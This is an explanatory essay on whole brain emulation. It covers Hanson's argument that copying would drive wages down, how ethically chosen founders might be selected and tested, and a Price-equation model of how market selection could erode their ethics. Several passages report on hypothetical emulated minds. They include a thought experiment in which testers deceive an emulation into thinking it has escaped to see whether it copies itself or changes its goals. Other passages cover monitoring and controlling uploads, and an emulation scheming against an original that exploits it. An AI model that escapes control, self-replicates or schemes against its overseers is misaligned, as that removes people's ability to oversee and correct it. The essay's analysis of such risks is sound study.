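# Market selection of emulated minds and whether it undoes the selection of ethical uploads

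## Emulated minds and the economics of copying workers

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer. If the model were faithful enough, it would talk, reason, remember and work as the scanned person would have. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but people have debated the consequences since at least the 1990s, mostly because an emulation would have a person's skills and, as a computer file, could be copied at little expense.

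One of those arguments concerns character. Whoever runs the first scans could practise ethical selection, choosing people for their honesty and benevolence in the hope that the emulations copied from them would share those traits. Once emulations work for pay, market selection also begins, as owners and lenders make many copies of the minds that earn more than they cost to run and few copies of the others. The two processes may favour different people. Ethical selection might happen only once, at the scanner, while market selection would continue for as long as copying was profitable, so the market could undo the original choice.

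The founder is the person whose brain is scanned, and also the first emulation made from that scan. A lineage is all the copies that descend from one founder. The running cost is the price of the hardware, power and bandwidth that keep one emulation going. Older texts call emulations "uploads", and some newer ones call them "ems". Since there are no human emulations to observe, every claim about how they would behave rests on argument, simple models, or analogy with things we can observe, such as people and firms.

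### Copying a mind without understanding it

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, sharply distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation reproduces them by running through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. Ethical selection depends on this difference because a founder's good character is only worth copying if it carries over to situations that nobody recorded, and a good imitation of a kind person's diary doesn't ensure that it will.

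The economist Robin Hanson gave the best-known account of how an emulation could come about and what it would do to wages. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines that scientists learn how small units of the brain (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) change state in response to their inputs. They then take one brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and run all the units on a computer. They don't need to know how billions of units together produce a mind that can do skilled work. Hanson compares this to porting software, in which a programmer who understands the language of an old program can move it to a new machine without understanding the program.

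An emulation is a file, so its owner can do things with it that nobody can do with a person. Copying means reading the state from one machine and writing it to another while the first keeps running. The two minds are identical at that moment, then diverge as their experiences differ. Speeding up means moving the emulation to faster hardware. In one of Hanson's illustrations, minds run about 260 times faster than ours, so they would experience a year in less than a day and a half. A saved state serves as a backup if the machine is destroyed, and lets an owner restart the same mind years later exactly as it was. Oesterheld points out in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* that emulations could travel over the internet. An owner can also delete an emulation as easily as any other file. Hanson considers copies that run out of money and face eviction from the hardware that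 runs them.

None of these operations requires knowing what any part of the file means. Rewriting a particular memory or loyalty would be much harder, because it would take either real knowledge of the brain or a lot of trial and error.

Hanson cautions that an emulation without some connection to the world would probably go mad, so it needs at least crude eyes, ears and hands, real or virtual. He also notes that some people will doubt that an emulation feels anything. He leaves that question open because an emulation must act as if it feels in order to act like the original, and the wage argument depends only on how emulations behave.

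### Why wages would fall

It takes about twenty-five years to raise and train a human lawyer, and Hanson thinks this slowness has protected wages. Human populations can in principle grow until they absorb every gain in wealth, but for the last few centuries economies have grown faster than populations, and wealth per person has risen. A copy of a trained emulated lawyer would be ready to work immediately, so the number of lawyers could grow as fast as factories can make computers, if someone will pay for them.

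Hanson starts with an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care either way whether copies of her exist. If someone offers to fund a copy, she might reasonably agree as long as she expects the copy to find its life worth living. For her, that means its wages cover some minimum standard of living. The copy doesn't need a gift of money to get started, because a lender can pay for its hardware and take repayment out of its wages. The deal works for both the lender and the copy if the copy's wages exceed its minimum by more than the repayments.

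The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Each new lawyer lowers the wage for contract law a little, and copying stops when the wage reaches the lowest level that a capable emulated lawyer will accept. Even if most emulated lawyers disliked this reasoning and refused to copy themselves, a few willing ones could fill the market. Hanson adds in a footnote that there must be enough willing lawyers to prevent a conspiracy to keep wages high. A large fraction of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one individual. Other trades would follow more slowly. If no emulation were trained for a trade, someone could borrow money to train one, then charge above cost for a while to recover the investment, much as software companies do.

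Wages can't stay below an emulation's running cost, because no lender will keep funding a mind that can't pay its own electricity bill. They could stop falling before they reach that level if every capable emulation held out for more than bare survival. Hanson concedes that few productive people today would work for subsistence, and says that wages would stop higher if values stayed fixed. He doesn't expect them to stay fixed, because copying would itself favour those willing to work for less.

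Wages could also stay up for other reasons. A lineage with a rare skill could make its copying decisions centrally and limit its own numbers, as a company with a patent can limit supply. Labour markets take time to absorb newcomers. A million near-identical minds may lack the variety that creative work needs, and early emulations without good bodies would threaten programmers' jobs well before janitors'. I think the lineage with a rare skill is the most serious exception, since it could keep its wages up until a rival learned the trade. The others mainly delay the fall in wages or confine it to some trades.

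### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that 1,000 contract lawyers, all human, each earn $100,000 a year, and that an equally skilled emulated lawyer costs $10,000 a year to run, including the lease on its hardware. Suppose also that the wage halves every time the number of lawyers quadruples.

The first emulated lawyer brings in $90,000 a year more than it costs. Its earnings for one year would pay for ten copies to run through the next, and with credit nobody has to wait the year. As the copies arrive, the market changes like this:

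| Lawyers at work | Wage | Surplus per emulation | All lawyers' wages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 | $100 million |
| 4,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 | $200 million |
| 16,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 | $400 million |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $1 billion |

At a wage of $25,000, most of the human lawyers have probably left, but a new emulation still earns two and a half times its running cost, so copying continues. It stops when the wage falls to the running cost of $10,000, or to $11,000 if lenders advance the year's running cost at 10% interest. An emulation that insisted on $30,000 would stop copying itself when there were about 11,000 lawyers, and emulations willing to work for less would then take over the trade.

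The last column depends heavily on the assumption about demand. If the wage halved with every doubling of the workforce, it would reach $10,000 at 10,000 lawyers, and their combined pay would never rise above $100 million. The shape of demand determines how many copies there are but does not affect the final wage. Hanson expects total wealth to grow, and he argues that ordinary people who owned a share of the companies lending to emulations could grow richer even as their own wages collapsed. People who had only their labour to sell would need help from taxes or charity.

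The surplus column matters most for the question of character. At a wage of $100,000, an emulation that costs $10,000 a year to run and gives a tenth of its income to charity still has a surplus of $80,000, so lenders will fund more like it. At a wage of $10,000, an emulation with the same running cost that gives away only 1% falls $100 short each year, so the market selects against it even though it gives less.

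### Where brain emulation stands

Emulating a brain takes a map of its wiring, called a connectome, and so far complete ones exist only for small animals. The largest by number of neurons, announced in September 2026 in *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), covers the full brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and took a decade to produce. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many, and Januszewski and Jain, both at Google, write that modelling it "remains out of reach". In mammals, researchers have mapped only samples the size of a grain of sand. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest human sample mapped at the level of single synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and human checkers had fully corrected only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.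 An emulation also requires knowing how the neurons behave, and nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short summary by Zanichelli and colleagues, names the shortage of experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

Working models of animal brains are at a similar stage. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems showed a model of about 140,000 fly neurons steering a virtual body that walked towards food, groomed itself and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's public claim, but the company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team chose by hand how brain signals should move the body, separately trained controllers produced the walking, and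 learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The absence of learning matters most for the economics, because a worker who can't form new memories can't learn a job or keep track of a task for a few hours. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* suggests that emulations of brains with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade. For humans, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates "likely a few decades". A newer Stanford project plans to spend five years collecting data for a digital twin of the human brain, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes that questions about its usefulness and feasibility remain.

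### Whether anyone would hire an emulation

All of this assumes that emulated workers are worth hiring. In 1994 that was reasonable if you agreed with Hanson that designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. On that view, computers would become powerful enough to run a human mind well before anyone knew how to program one, and copying a brain would be the shortcut. He based this on nine years in AI research and admitted that many of his colleagues disagreed. He also said that human-level AI at a competitive hardware cost would end the era of emulations.

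Human-level AI may now arrive before emulated minds. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, write that the leading AI companies are making impressive progress towards general intelligence, while detailed emulations of the human brain may be decades away, if they are feasible at all. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong memo, predicts that AI of general human ability will probably arrive within five to ten years, and that it is very unlikely anyone will have scanned a human brain by then. These forecasts could be wrong, but it is no longer obvious that emulations will come first, as Hanson assumed.

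Cheap AI would price emulations out of work, as emulations were expected to do to people. In the lawyer example, if an AI system could draft contracts equally well for $1,000 a year (another invented figure), competition among AI suppliers would pull the price of the work down towards $1,000. An emulation that costs $10,000 a year to run would then lose about $9,000 a year, however hard it worked and however few pleasures it asked for, and no lender would fund a copy of it to do that work.

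The gap could be far wider at the start. The memo estimates, very roughly, that a single emulation running at human speed would need between 10,000 and 40,000 of the H100 chips that AI companies use. If each chip rents for one dollar an hour, the low end comes to about $88 million a year, almost nine thousand times the running cost in the example. On the memo's central figure, all the AI chips forecast to exist at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 emulations. Better methods and cheaper chips would lower the cost, perhaps greatly. But the same chips could run AI, and an employer who can choose between the two will compare what each produces per dollar.

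Emulations might still find work if AI did most of a job but left some part that only a human mind could do. AI might even raise their pay by making the rest of the job cheap. Political limits on AI could also create demand for emulations. In Bradley and Saad's scenario, AI systems cause a string of disasters in the 2030s and governments ban anything more advanced. By 2080 brain emulation has become the most promising way forward, and a company is selling copies of one emulation to a long waiting list of customers. Bradley and Saad offer the scenario as a thought experiment about ethics, not a prediction, but Hanson's economics would apply in it even though AI had arrived first.

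Market selection among emulations would be weak if they were not good value for some large body of work. People might still make emulations for science, or to outlive their bodies, but few investors would copy the profitable ones by the million, and the founders' character would be under much less commercial pressure. Everything that follows about the market undoing ethical selection therefore depends on emulations being good value for such work.

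### The argument in six premises

Falling wages alone do no harm to good character. If honesty and kindness cost nothing, ethical emulations could work for the running cost as well as anyone else, and if every mind available for copying were equally good, it wouldn't matter which ones the lenders preferred. Getting from Hanson's economics to the disappearance of the founders' ethics takes some further premises:

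1. **Those who run the first scans can choose founders for their ethics.** They can recognise good character well enough to select for it, and the scan preserves it.
2. **Copying follows profit.** Owners and lenders make more copies of the minds that earn more above their running cost.
3. **Some ethical traits lower profit.** A lawyer who refuses to mislead the other side, or who gives part of her income away, may bring in less than an equally skilled lawyer who does neither.
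4. **Competition leaves little slack.** With wages close to the running cost, a lineage can't pay for its scruples out of a comfortable surplus.
5. **Less ethical variants exist or arise.** Someone scans a different kind of founder, or some copies of a good founder change.
6. **No institution prevents their spread.** Laws, taxes, contracts and agreements among the emulations all fail to stop the more profitable variants from multiplying.

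Therefore, a shrinking share of working emulations still holds to the ethics for which people chose the founders.

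## Choosing ethical people to emulate

The argument assumes that the people who run the first scans can tell who is good. Ethical selection means choosing which minds to copy, and how many times, based on their good character and benevolent values rather than their earnings. It requires a varied pool of candidates, some idea of what good character is, evidence about who has it, and enough control over the hardware to refuse to copy anyone else.

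Discussions of the idea tend to mix up three activities. Choosing founders means deciding which people to scan, based on how they differ. Choosing among copies means comparing existing emulations and making more of those that behaved well. Copies of a single founder start out identical, so a tester can only choose between them once different experiences have changed them. Cultivation means teaching, training or editing a mind after its scan to improve its values. It isn't strictly selection, because it changes a mind instead of picking one. An owner could use the same tools to make a mind more profitable.

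### The case for starting with good people

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* raises the possibility that a single uploaded brain could grow into a vast population. If that happened, a mistake in choosing whom to upload would affect every copy.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes shaping the character of early emulations "through careful selection, testing, and cultivation". He expects competition to favour superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He thinks superorganisms could eventually end the competition by agreeing to form a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. By then, though, competition might have produced emulations with values that humanity would find quite inhuman,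 and those emulations would control the singleton. If the first emulations are benevolent, their descendants' values would have to change more before becoming inhuman.

On this account, ethical selection only has to give the founders' values enough of a head start to survive until somebody stops the competition, which is much easier than withstanding market selection forever. But Shulman gives the proposal just two sentences at the end of a short paper, and he doesn't explain how anyone would select ethical people.

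In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon calls emulations "a relatively known quantity" compared with AI that people design from scratch. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of a human mind.) Emulations would start with human values, and because they'd behave more or less like people, people could prepare safeguards before the technology arrived. She also argues that a project with a lead over its rivals could use its emulations to design safety measures. The United States built a nuclear bomb four years before the next country did. With a similar lead, emulations running at a thousand times human speed would have four thousand years of working time before a rival caught up.

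Familiar minds aren't necessarily good, as Salamon illustrated with a picture of marching soldiers. Still, familiarity particularly helps with ethical selection, because people have a lifetime's practice at judging human character and none at judging an alien mind. Editing an emulation would erode this advantage. Salamon warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman, so her argument supports choosing founders and testing copies more than ambitious cultivation.

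According to *Whole brain emulation*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, emulations may be less intelligent than other forms of AI. Somebody may then build those other forms too, which would put the world through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Salamon was least certain about whether emulation could come before other forms of AI, and it now looks likely to come after them. That badly weakens the case for emulation as a platform for safe AI, though her points about testing minds would still apply to emulations that arrived later.

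### Tests that only work on copies

A tester can offer an emulation a bribe a thousand times without it remembering any earlier offer, by saving its state beforehand and restarting from that state after each answer. A person can't be tested this way, because she remembers the first offer, and if she reported it, the second will look like a trap. Repeating the test exactly would reveal little, since the same mind in the same circumstances should give much the same answer. So the tester changes something each time, such as the sum, the excuse that comes with it, or whether the offer arrives late on a bad day.

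The number of trials matters because so many copies may eventually go to work. Suppose, as an invented example, that an emulated lawyer would accept one in every hundred bribes she was offered. A single staged offer would fail to reveal this 99 times out of 100, while 300 varied offers would fail only about one time in twenty. If a million copies of her each received one real offer, they would accept about 10,000 bribes. To be 95% sure that she would accept fewer than one in a million, a tester would need about three million trials. Nobody could run that many on a person, but a tester with enough money could run them on copies of an emulation. These calculations assume that the staged offers resemble the real ones.

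Restarting also lets a tester run an emulation twice from the same state, changing only one detail, to learn whether tiredness or money, for example, made the difference. Salamon compares the possibilities to the panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates could be watched at any time. A project could test somebody, restart them from the beginning, retest them, and fit them into a carefully defined role. She adds that moral objections might prevent this.

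The results would also cover more minds than a job interview, which covers only one applicant. Every copy made from a saved state begins with the same motives and loyalties, so the state's owner can learn about all of them by testing it. The results become less reliable as copies gain experience. Under Shulman's drastic remedy, each copy works for a limited time, consents to deletion, and is replaced by a fresh copy of the state that passed the tests.

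Shulman also expects testers to observe the emulation's software directly. That could expose a liar who controls her words and her face, but it requires a better understanding of the brain than copying does, because testers could have a complete recording of a brain refusing a bribe and still not know why it refused. They could record the emulation behaving honestly and dishonestly in thousands of staged situations and look for patterns that distinguish the two. No one knows whether such patterns exist or would hold in new situations.

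The candidate may also realise that a test is staged. A founder who volunteers for ethical selection knows that the programme tests its emulations, and so does every copy of her. Bradley and Saad compare a mind in this position to a prisoner, who has good reasons to behave well without sharing the prison's aims. To get around this, OpenMind, the company in their thought experiment, repeatedly tricks its emulation, Emma, into believing that she has escaped into the real world, then watches whether she copies herself, changes her own goals or tries to exterminate her enemies.

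### A screening example

Even a very good test passes some people who would misuse power. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 candidates, 100 would misuse power. The test catches 95 of them and wrongly rejects 90 of the other 900, or 10%. Of the 815 who pass, five would misuse power, so their share has fallen from 10% to about 0.6%.

Suppose a programme screens a very large number of people this way and picks *n* founders at random from those who pass. The chance that at least one of them is bad is 1 − 0.99387^*n*.

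| Founders | Chance of at least one bad founder | Each founder's share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 100% |
| 10 | 6% | 10% |
| 50 | 26% | 2% |
| 150 | 60% | 0.7% |
| 500 | 95% | 0.2% |

On average, 0.6% of the founders are bad, whatever the size of the group. A project with one founder nearly always gets a good person, but the result is ruinous when it doesn't. A project with 150 founders will probably include someone bad, but well over a hundred good founders will be there to keep that person in check.

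In *A world of competing human emulations*, a comment thread on the 2025 LessWrong post *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, the post's author suggests emulating more than ten people once the technology has been well tested, and perhaps everyone eventually. If some of them turn out to be sociopaths, the author expects the others to band together and enforce norms, as people do now. That hope is reasonable while a bad founder makes up 0.7% of the population, but nothing in the example keeps that share fixed once copying begins. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has also argued that screening can't be enough by itself.

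A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent, about 0.03% of those who passed both tests would be bad, and a group of 150 would have a 5% chance of including one. But the five bad candidates who passed the first test may be excellent liars who would also pass the second. In that case, the second test would reject another 81 good candidates and no bad ones, and the chance of a bad founder among 150 would rise slightly, to 64%. This is a good reason to test copies as well as conduct interviews, since a person who can charm an interviewer may still accept a staged bribe after hundreds of trials.

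### Whose idea of good character

The example treats "would misuse power" as a plain fact about each candidate, but people disagree about what counts as misuse. The LessWrong post proposes choosing the first few batches of founders for philosophical competence, so that they don't lock in some misconception. A commenter replies that many people would oppose this because the founders' values would not represent theirs. For example, the commenter believes that philosophical competence correlates with atheism, in which case atheists would be heavily overrepresented among the founders. Other criteria would have the same problem, since any standard demanding enough to be useful will probably favor some groups over others.

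Sincere selectors could also choose terribly. Another commenter worries about religious ancestors who might willingly have used forms of mind control that the commenter considers worse than death, and about preachers who seemed suspiciously pleased that Hell exists. A committee of such people would have chosen founders it considered very good.

The post's author, if given a place in the first batch of uploads, would probably try to bring a lot of rationalists (members of the community around LessWrong) into the second. This is probably a typical response. The people who are uploaded first may well choose who comes next, and they will find good character easiest to recognise in people like themselves.

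Shulman expects the best candidates to combine productivity and values with views about personal identity that let them accept deletion. One of his examples is a soldier who would give her life for her country a hundred million times, provided that other copies could carry on her projects. Her readiness to die could come from kindness or from fanaticism. Shulman recognises that copies with stable, matching values could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or an appalling and permanent totalitarianism. Testing can establish that a mind will stick to its values, but somebody still has to judge whether those values are good.

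A programme could avoid much of the disagreement over who is ethical by only rejecting people, without trying to rank the rest. People who disagree about religion and politics can usually agree not to emulate a swindler or a torturer. But this selection is weaker, because someone who has done nothing terrible may not be especially good.

### Good character and great power

Candidates show their character among equals, who can answer back, sue them or leave. Dearnaley (2023) argues in *3. Uploading* that even the best of them could not be trusted with superhuman abilities. A person can have human values without caring about other people's interests, as Stalin did. Most people have a conscience but also want things for themselves, so societies need laws and locks to keep those wants in check. An agent that others could safely trust with such abilities would have no self-interested desires.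 Dearnaley compares it to an angel and thinks that even extremely good parents fall short. He expects that a very moral person with superhuman abilities would risk becoming a micromanaging autocrat.

He argues from history, finding that hardly any autocrats served their citizens well. He admits that autocrats may be a biased sample. This weakens the argument considerably, because many of them fought for power and a sensible programme would reject such people. However, people who volunteer to be copied a million times may have an inflated view of themselves.

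The strength of the objection also depends on how much power the founders would get. One emulated contract lawyer among 100,000, working for little more than its running cost, has less power than most human lawyers have today. The danger is greatest for small groups with long leads. Salamon's four thousand years of uncontested working time could give a handful of founders an extraordinary advantage, but it would also give them time to change. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* expresses trust that an emulation of its author would care about the original, but also a suspicion that the emulation would drift away from the original over time without countermeasures. No test at the time of scanning can rule out this value drift, meaning a change in what an emulation cares about.

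Testing copies of candidates could partly solve this problem. If power brings out an existing flaw, giving a copy staged power might reveal it. If power corrupts slowly, a tester can leave the copy in a staged office for a long time. At the 260-fold speed in one of Hanson's illustrations, ten years in office would take two weeks. But the copy must believe the office is real, and staging absolute power would require building a convincing world. Suppose the test therefore catches only half of the people who would abuse absolute power, and the other numbers stay the same. About 5.8% of those who passed would then be people who would abuse it, and a group of 150 founders would include about nine of them.

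Dearnaley's solution is to police uploads with a legal system run by a trustworthy AI much smarter than any of them. A commenter on his post suggests editing, monitoring and controlling the upload instead. The commenter argues that researchers already know a lot about brains and, with full access to an uploaded brain, could produce something far better aligned with human interests than a relatively unknown artificial network. The commenter admits that enslaving and experimenting on a humanlike mind is dystopian, but would accept it if humanity's survival were at stake.

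### What testing does to the minds tested

Bradley and Saad describe what such a programme might involve. In their scenario, OpenMind puts Emma through social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals survive. When she makes undesirable choices, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. It also induces stress or fear when she has unwanted thoughts, until those thoughts stop. One stage lasts about ten million subjective years, but just under two calendar years. A later stage, in which copies of her get apparent chances to conspire with one another, lasts about ten billion subjective years.

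Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in OpenMind's treatment of Emma: it creates her for its own ends, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her constantly, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political say. Choosing founders by interview and past conduct involves hardly any of these wrongs. Testing copies and cultivation promise more knowledge and control but are harder to defend. Deception, surveillance, confinement and destruction come mainly from testing, while brainwashing and stunting come from cultivation.

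The argument rests on moral judgements about an imagined case. Bradley and Saad don't claim that ethical testing is impossible, but they say that testers must justify what they do, and they find the obvious justifications weak. One is that Emma could have enough pleasure to outweigh the harm. They reply that benefiting someone doesn't erase a wrong done to her, and that a later copy's happy life does nothing for an earlier copy that suffered and no longer exists. Another is that a less scrupulous rival would treat emulations worse. But every company could say the same, and by acting on it they would create the race they feared. Even if it is doubtful that Emma is conscious, Bradley and Saad think that even a 1% chance that she has interests like ours would leave the testers with a lot to justify, given how many copies and years are involved.

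Consent is a stronger reply for a founder than for Emma. Emma begins as an average of thousands of brains, with no coherent wishes, so she can't agree to the process that forms her. A founder is an adult who can read the plan before the scan and agree that testers may deceive her copies. Each copy would remember agreeing. But Bradley and Saad's other points about consent still apply. They think stronger evidence of consent is needed when a procedure does severe harm and mainly benefits others, as when someone donates a kidney to a stranger. They also note that consent at one time doesn't guarantee consent later. A copy in the middle of a staged bereavement can't withdraw from a test it doesn't know about.

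Founders will also disagree about what deletion is. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers whether a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards survival, and slightly fewer towards death. Someone who thinks the person survives might regard deleting a recently made copy as no worse than losing the memory of an evening. A programme that accepted only such people would again select for something other than goodness, and it might lose conscientious candidates who refuse to put any mind through the tests.

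Treating an emulation badly could also spoil the ethical character its original was chosen for. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests that an emulation might scheme against an original who forced it to work constantly for no reward. Its author wouldn't exploit an emulation this way, and half-seriously practises for the situation by not squashing bugs.

Gentler testing would make the group less safe. If a programme stopped deceiving candidates and staging suffering, and its test then caught 80% of the bad candidates instead of 95%, about 2.4% of those who passed would be bad. A group of 150 founders would have a 97% chance of including at least one. Other wrongs, such as deleting rejected minds, would be easier to avoid. If the programme scanned all 1,000 candidates before testing them, the original test would reject 185, 90 of them wrongly. Keeping one copy of each running in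 comfort would cost $1.85 million a year at the running cost in the lawyer example. A government or a large charity could easily pay that, but a company would have an expense that its competitors could avoid by deleting the minds they rejected.

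## How the market decides which minds are copied

Market selection is the extra copying of minds that earn more than they cost to run. It doesn't require anyone to dislike ethical minds. For example, a lender who funds copies of whoever repays most reliably is practising market selection, even if he has never asked what the borrowers care about.

Economists have long argued this way about firms. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) quotes Alchian's 1950 claim that the firms that survive are the ones that actually make profits, whatever their reasoning or motives. In another paper, Blume and Easley model firms whose size depends on the earnings they retain, much as the size of a lineage would depend on the earnings it spent on copies. If anything, selection should act more reliably on emulations than on firms, because a new copy starts with all the habits of the emulation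 it came from, while a firm that doubles in size has to hire strangers who may not share its habits.

### Hanson's argument about values

Human values can also evolve, because people with some values have more children than others, but this is slow. Hanson points out that a few centuries are only about a dozen human generations. Meanwhile, people happily do things that leave them with fewer descendants. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) observes that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible should probably donate as much sperm as he can, and that most people have no great desire to do anything like that.

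Hanson thinks emulations would make the evolution of values fast again, because copying is quick and copies would inherit values much more reliably than children do. As wages fell, the population would increasingly consist of capable people who accept low wages and value life even when it is hard. Before long, the dominant values would be those of the few founders willing to work for the least. Hanson measures wages per piece of work, not per hour, so a lawyer who demands twice the hourly pay but drafts three times as many contracts in that hour would still outcompete other lawyers.

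Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with "extreme and pliable values" rather than waiting to see who prospered, because such people would be the most likely to repay a loan. Hanson expects lenders to search among new candidates for scanning as well as existing copies.

Extreme values needn't be bad. A nun who wants very little for herself and sees drafting contracts as a service to others would be an excellent borrower. Pliable values are harder to reconcile with good character, because being trustworthy partly means refusing to do certain things whatever the job requires. A candidate might also accept poverty for her copies because she doesn't regard them as herself and doesn't care what happens to them, and the lender would have no financial reason to object.

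How extreme the winners are depends partly on how many people the lenders can choose from. If one person in a million had the ideal temperament, about 8,000 such people would be alive today. In *The Age of Em*, his later book on emulations, Hanson (2016) expects the 1,000 most productive lineages to earn most of the wages. In a critique published by Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan objects that Hanson keeps inferring how emulations would behave from how humans typically behave. He asks why lenders who copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans. This is a problem for ethical selection too, because Salamon's point that emulations are a relatively known quantity is less reassuring if the market favours people unlike anyone most of us have met.

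Hanson expects emulations that are shy about copying to lose out, along with those that copy themselves wildly because they like having copies around. The wild copiers would be numerous for a while, then fall behind in both wealth and population. Over many rounds, selection would favour whatever gave a lineage the best long-term return on its investments. It wouldn't favour poverty for its own sake, and would remove only the comforts that didn't improve an emulation's work enough to cover their cost.

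This account relies on an analogy with biological evolution, which critics have challenged. In a Cato Unbound exchange (2014), Barkow claims that a species with advanced technology can adapt its environment to itself, so the environment need no longer select it. Hanson replies that creatures have always altered their surroundings a little without escaping selection, and that new design technologies should make evolution much faster. Barkow is right that people could change the conditions that decide which minds are profitable. But they would have to do it deliberately and together, since a single lender who ignored profit would have less money to lend.

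### An equation for selection

Hanson's argument combines two kinds of change: lenders copy some minds more than others, and minds themselves change. George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, found an equation that separates them. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives it in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

The letters can stand for many things. To follow the spread of unscrupulous emulations, they can have these meanings:

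- *z* is 1 for an emulation that would take any job and 0 for one that would refuse some jobs on ethical grounds.
- z̄ is the average of *z*, which is the share of the population that would take any job.
- Δz̄ is the change in that share over one copying round, meaning one cycle in which earnings pay for new copies.
- *w* is fitness, the number of emulations that one emulation has turned into by the end of the round, counting itself if it is still running. The average of *w* is w̄.
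- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and *z*: the average of *w* times *z*, minus the average of *w* times the average of *z*. It is positive if the emulations that would take any job get more copies than the others.
- Δ*z* is the average *z* of an emulation's copies at the end of the round, minus its own *z* at the start.
- E means the average over the whole starting population.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the covariance part the selection term and the other part the transmission term. The selection term captures unequal copying, and the transmission term captures change within lineages, such as when a copy learns to ignore its conscience. If every copy keeps its original's values, Δ*z* is zero and the selection term accounts for the whole change, as *The Price Equation Program* notes.

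The same equation works if *w* and *z* describe whole lineages instead of single emulations. A lineage's average could then change because its members changed, or because an owner made more copies of its less scrupulous members. Frank explains that applying the equation again inside each group separates these causes. Economists already use the equation to model the evolution of firms, according to *The generalized Price equation* (2020). *From Firms to Computation* (2025) uses the two-level version to separate competition between organisations from selection inside them.

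Some biologists think the equation is empty. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer's joke that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly this. Both sides have a point. Since the equation is true of any population, it can't show that unethical emulations would win. It does show that, for them to win, either less scrupulous emulations must get more copies or copies must become less scrupulous than their originals.

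### How fast a small advantage works

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that every lineage spends all its earnings on running copies, and that ethical emulations refuse 5% of the work they could do. They earn 5% less than equally skilled rivals, so they can afford 5% fewer copies in the next round. This holds at any wage, because the refusals reduce earnings by the same fraction. The rivals outgrow them by slightly more than 5% per round, but the calculations below use 5%.

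In the earlier screening example, five of every 815 people who passed the test, or about 0.61%, would misuse power. Suppose that these five would also take any job, that the other 810 would refuse some, and that nobody's values change. Suppose also that in the first round *w* is 1 for the ethical emulations and 1.05 for the rest. The covariance is then 0.05 × 0.00613 × 0.99387, or about 0.0003, and w̄ is almost exactly 1, so the unscrupulous share rises by 0.03 percentage points, from 0.61% to 0.64%.

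At the start, there is one unscrupulous emulation for every 162 ethical ones. Each round multiplies the ratio of unscrupulous to ethical emulations by 1.05. After *n* rounds the ratio is 1.05ⁿ/162, so the two groups are equal in size after about 104 rounds.

| Copying rounds | Unscrupulous share, 5% advantage | Unscrupulous share, 1% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 7% | 1.0% |
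| 104 | 50% | 1.7% |
| 150 | 90% | 2.7% |
| 199 | 99% | 4.3% |
| 511 | over 99.9% | 50% |

The unscrupulous share grows slowly at first because selection acts fastest on an evenly mixed population. After 50 rounds, 93% of the population is still ethical, and anyone who surveyed it then might wrongly conclude that the original choice had worked. By the time the groups are equal, the unscrupulous share is rising by 1.2 percentage points a round, forty times as fast as at the start.

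Better screening would help less than reducing the competitive advantage of unethical emulations. A second test whose mistakes are independent of the first's would cut the bad founders to about 0.03% but delay the halfway point by only 59 rounds. Reducing the advantage from 5% to 1% would delay it by more than 400. A programme with a limited budget should therefore focus more on reducing the competitive disadvantage of ethical behaviour than on removing the last few bad founders.

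How many years this takes depends on the length of a round. If lineages turn earnings into copies once a year, 104 rounds take about a century, which leaves plenty of time for governments to notice. If they do it monthly, the same change takes less than nine years. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less.

The table also assumes that the advantage stays the same for hundreds of rounds. The Price equation doesn't supply this assumption because, as Frank explains, its general form doesn't contain enough information to follow a population through repeated rounds of selection. If clients learned to recognise unscrupulous lawyers and avoid them, the advantage might disappear long before round 104.

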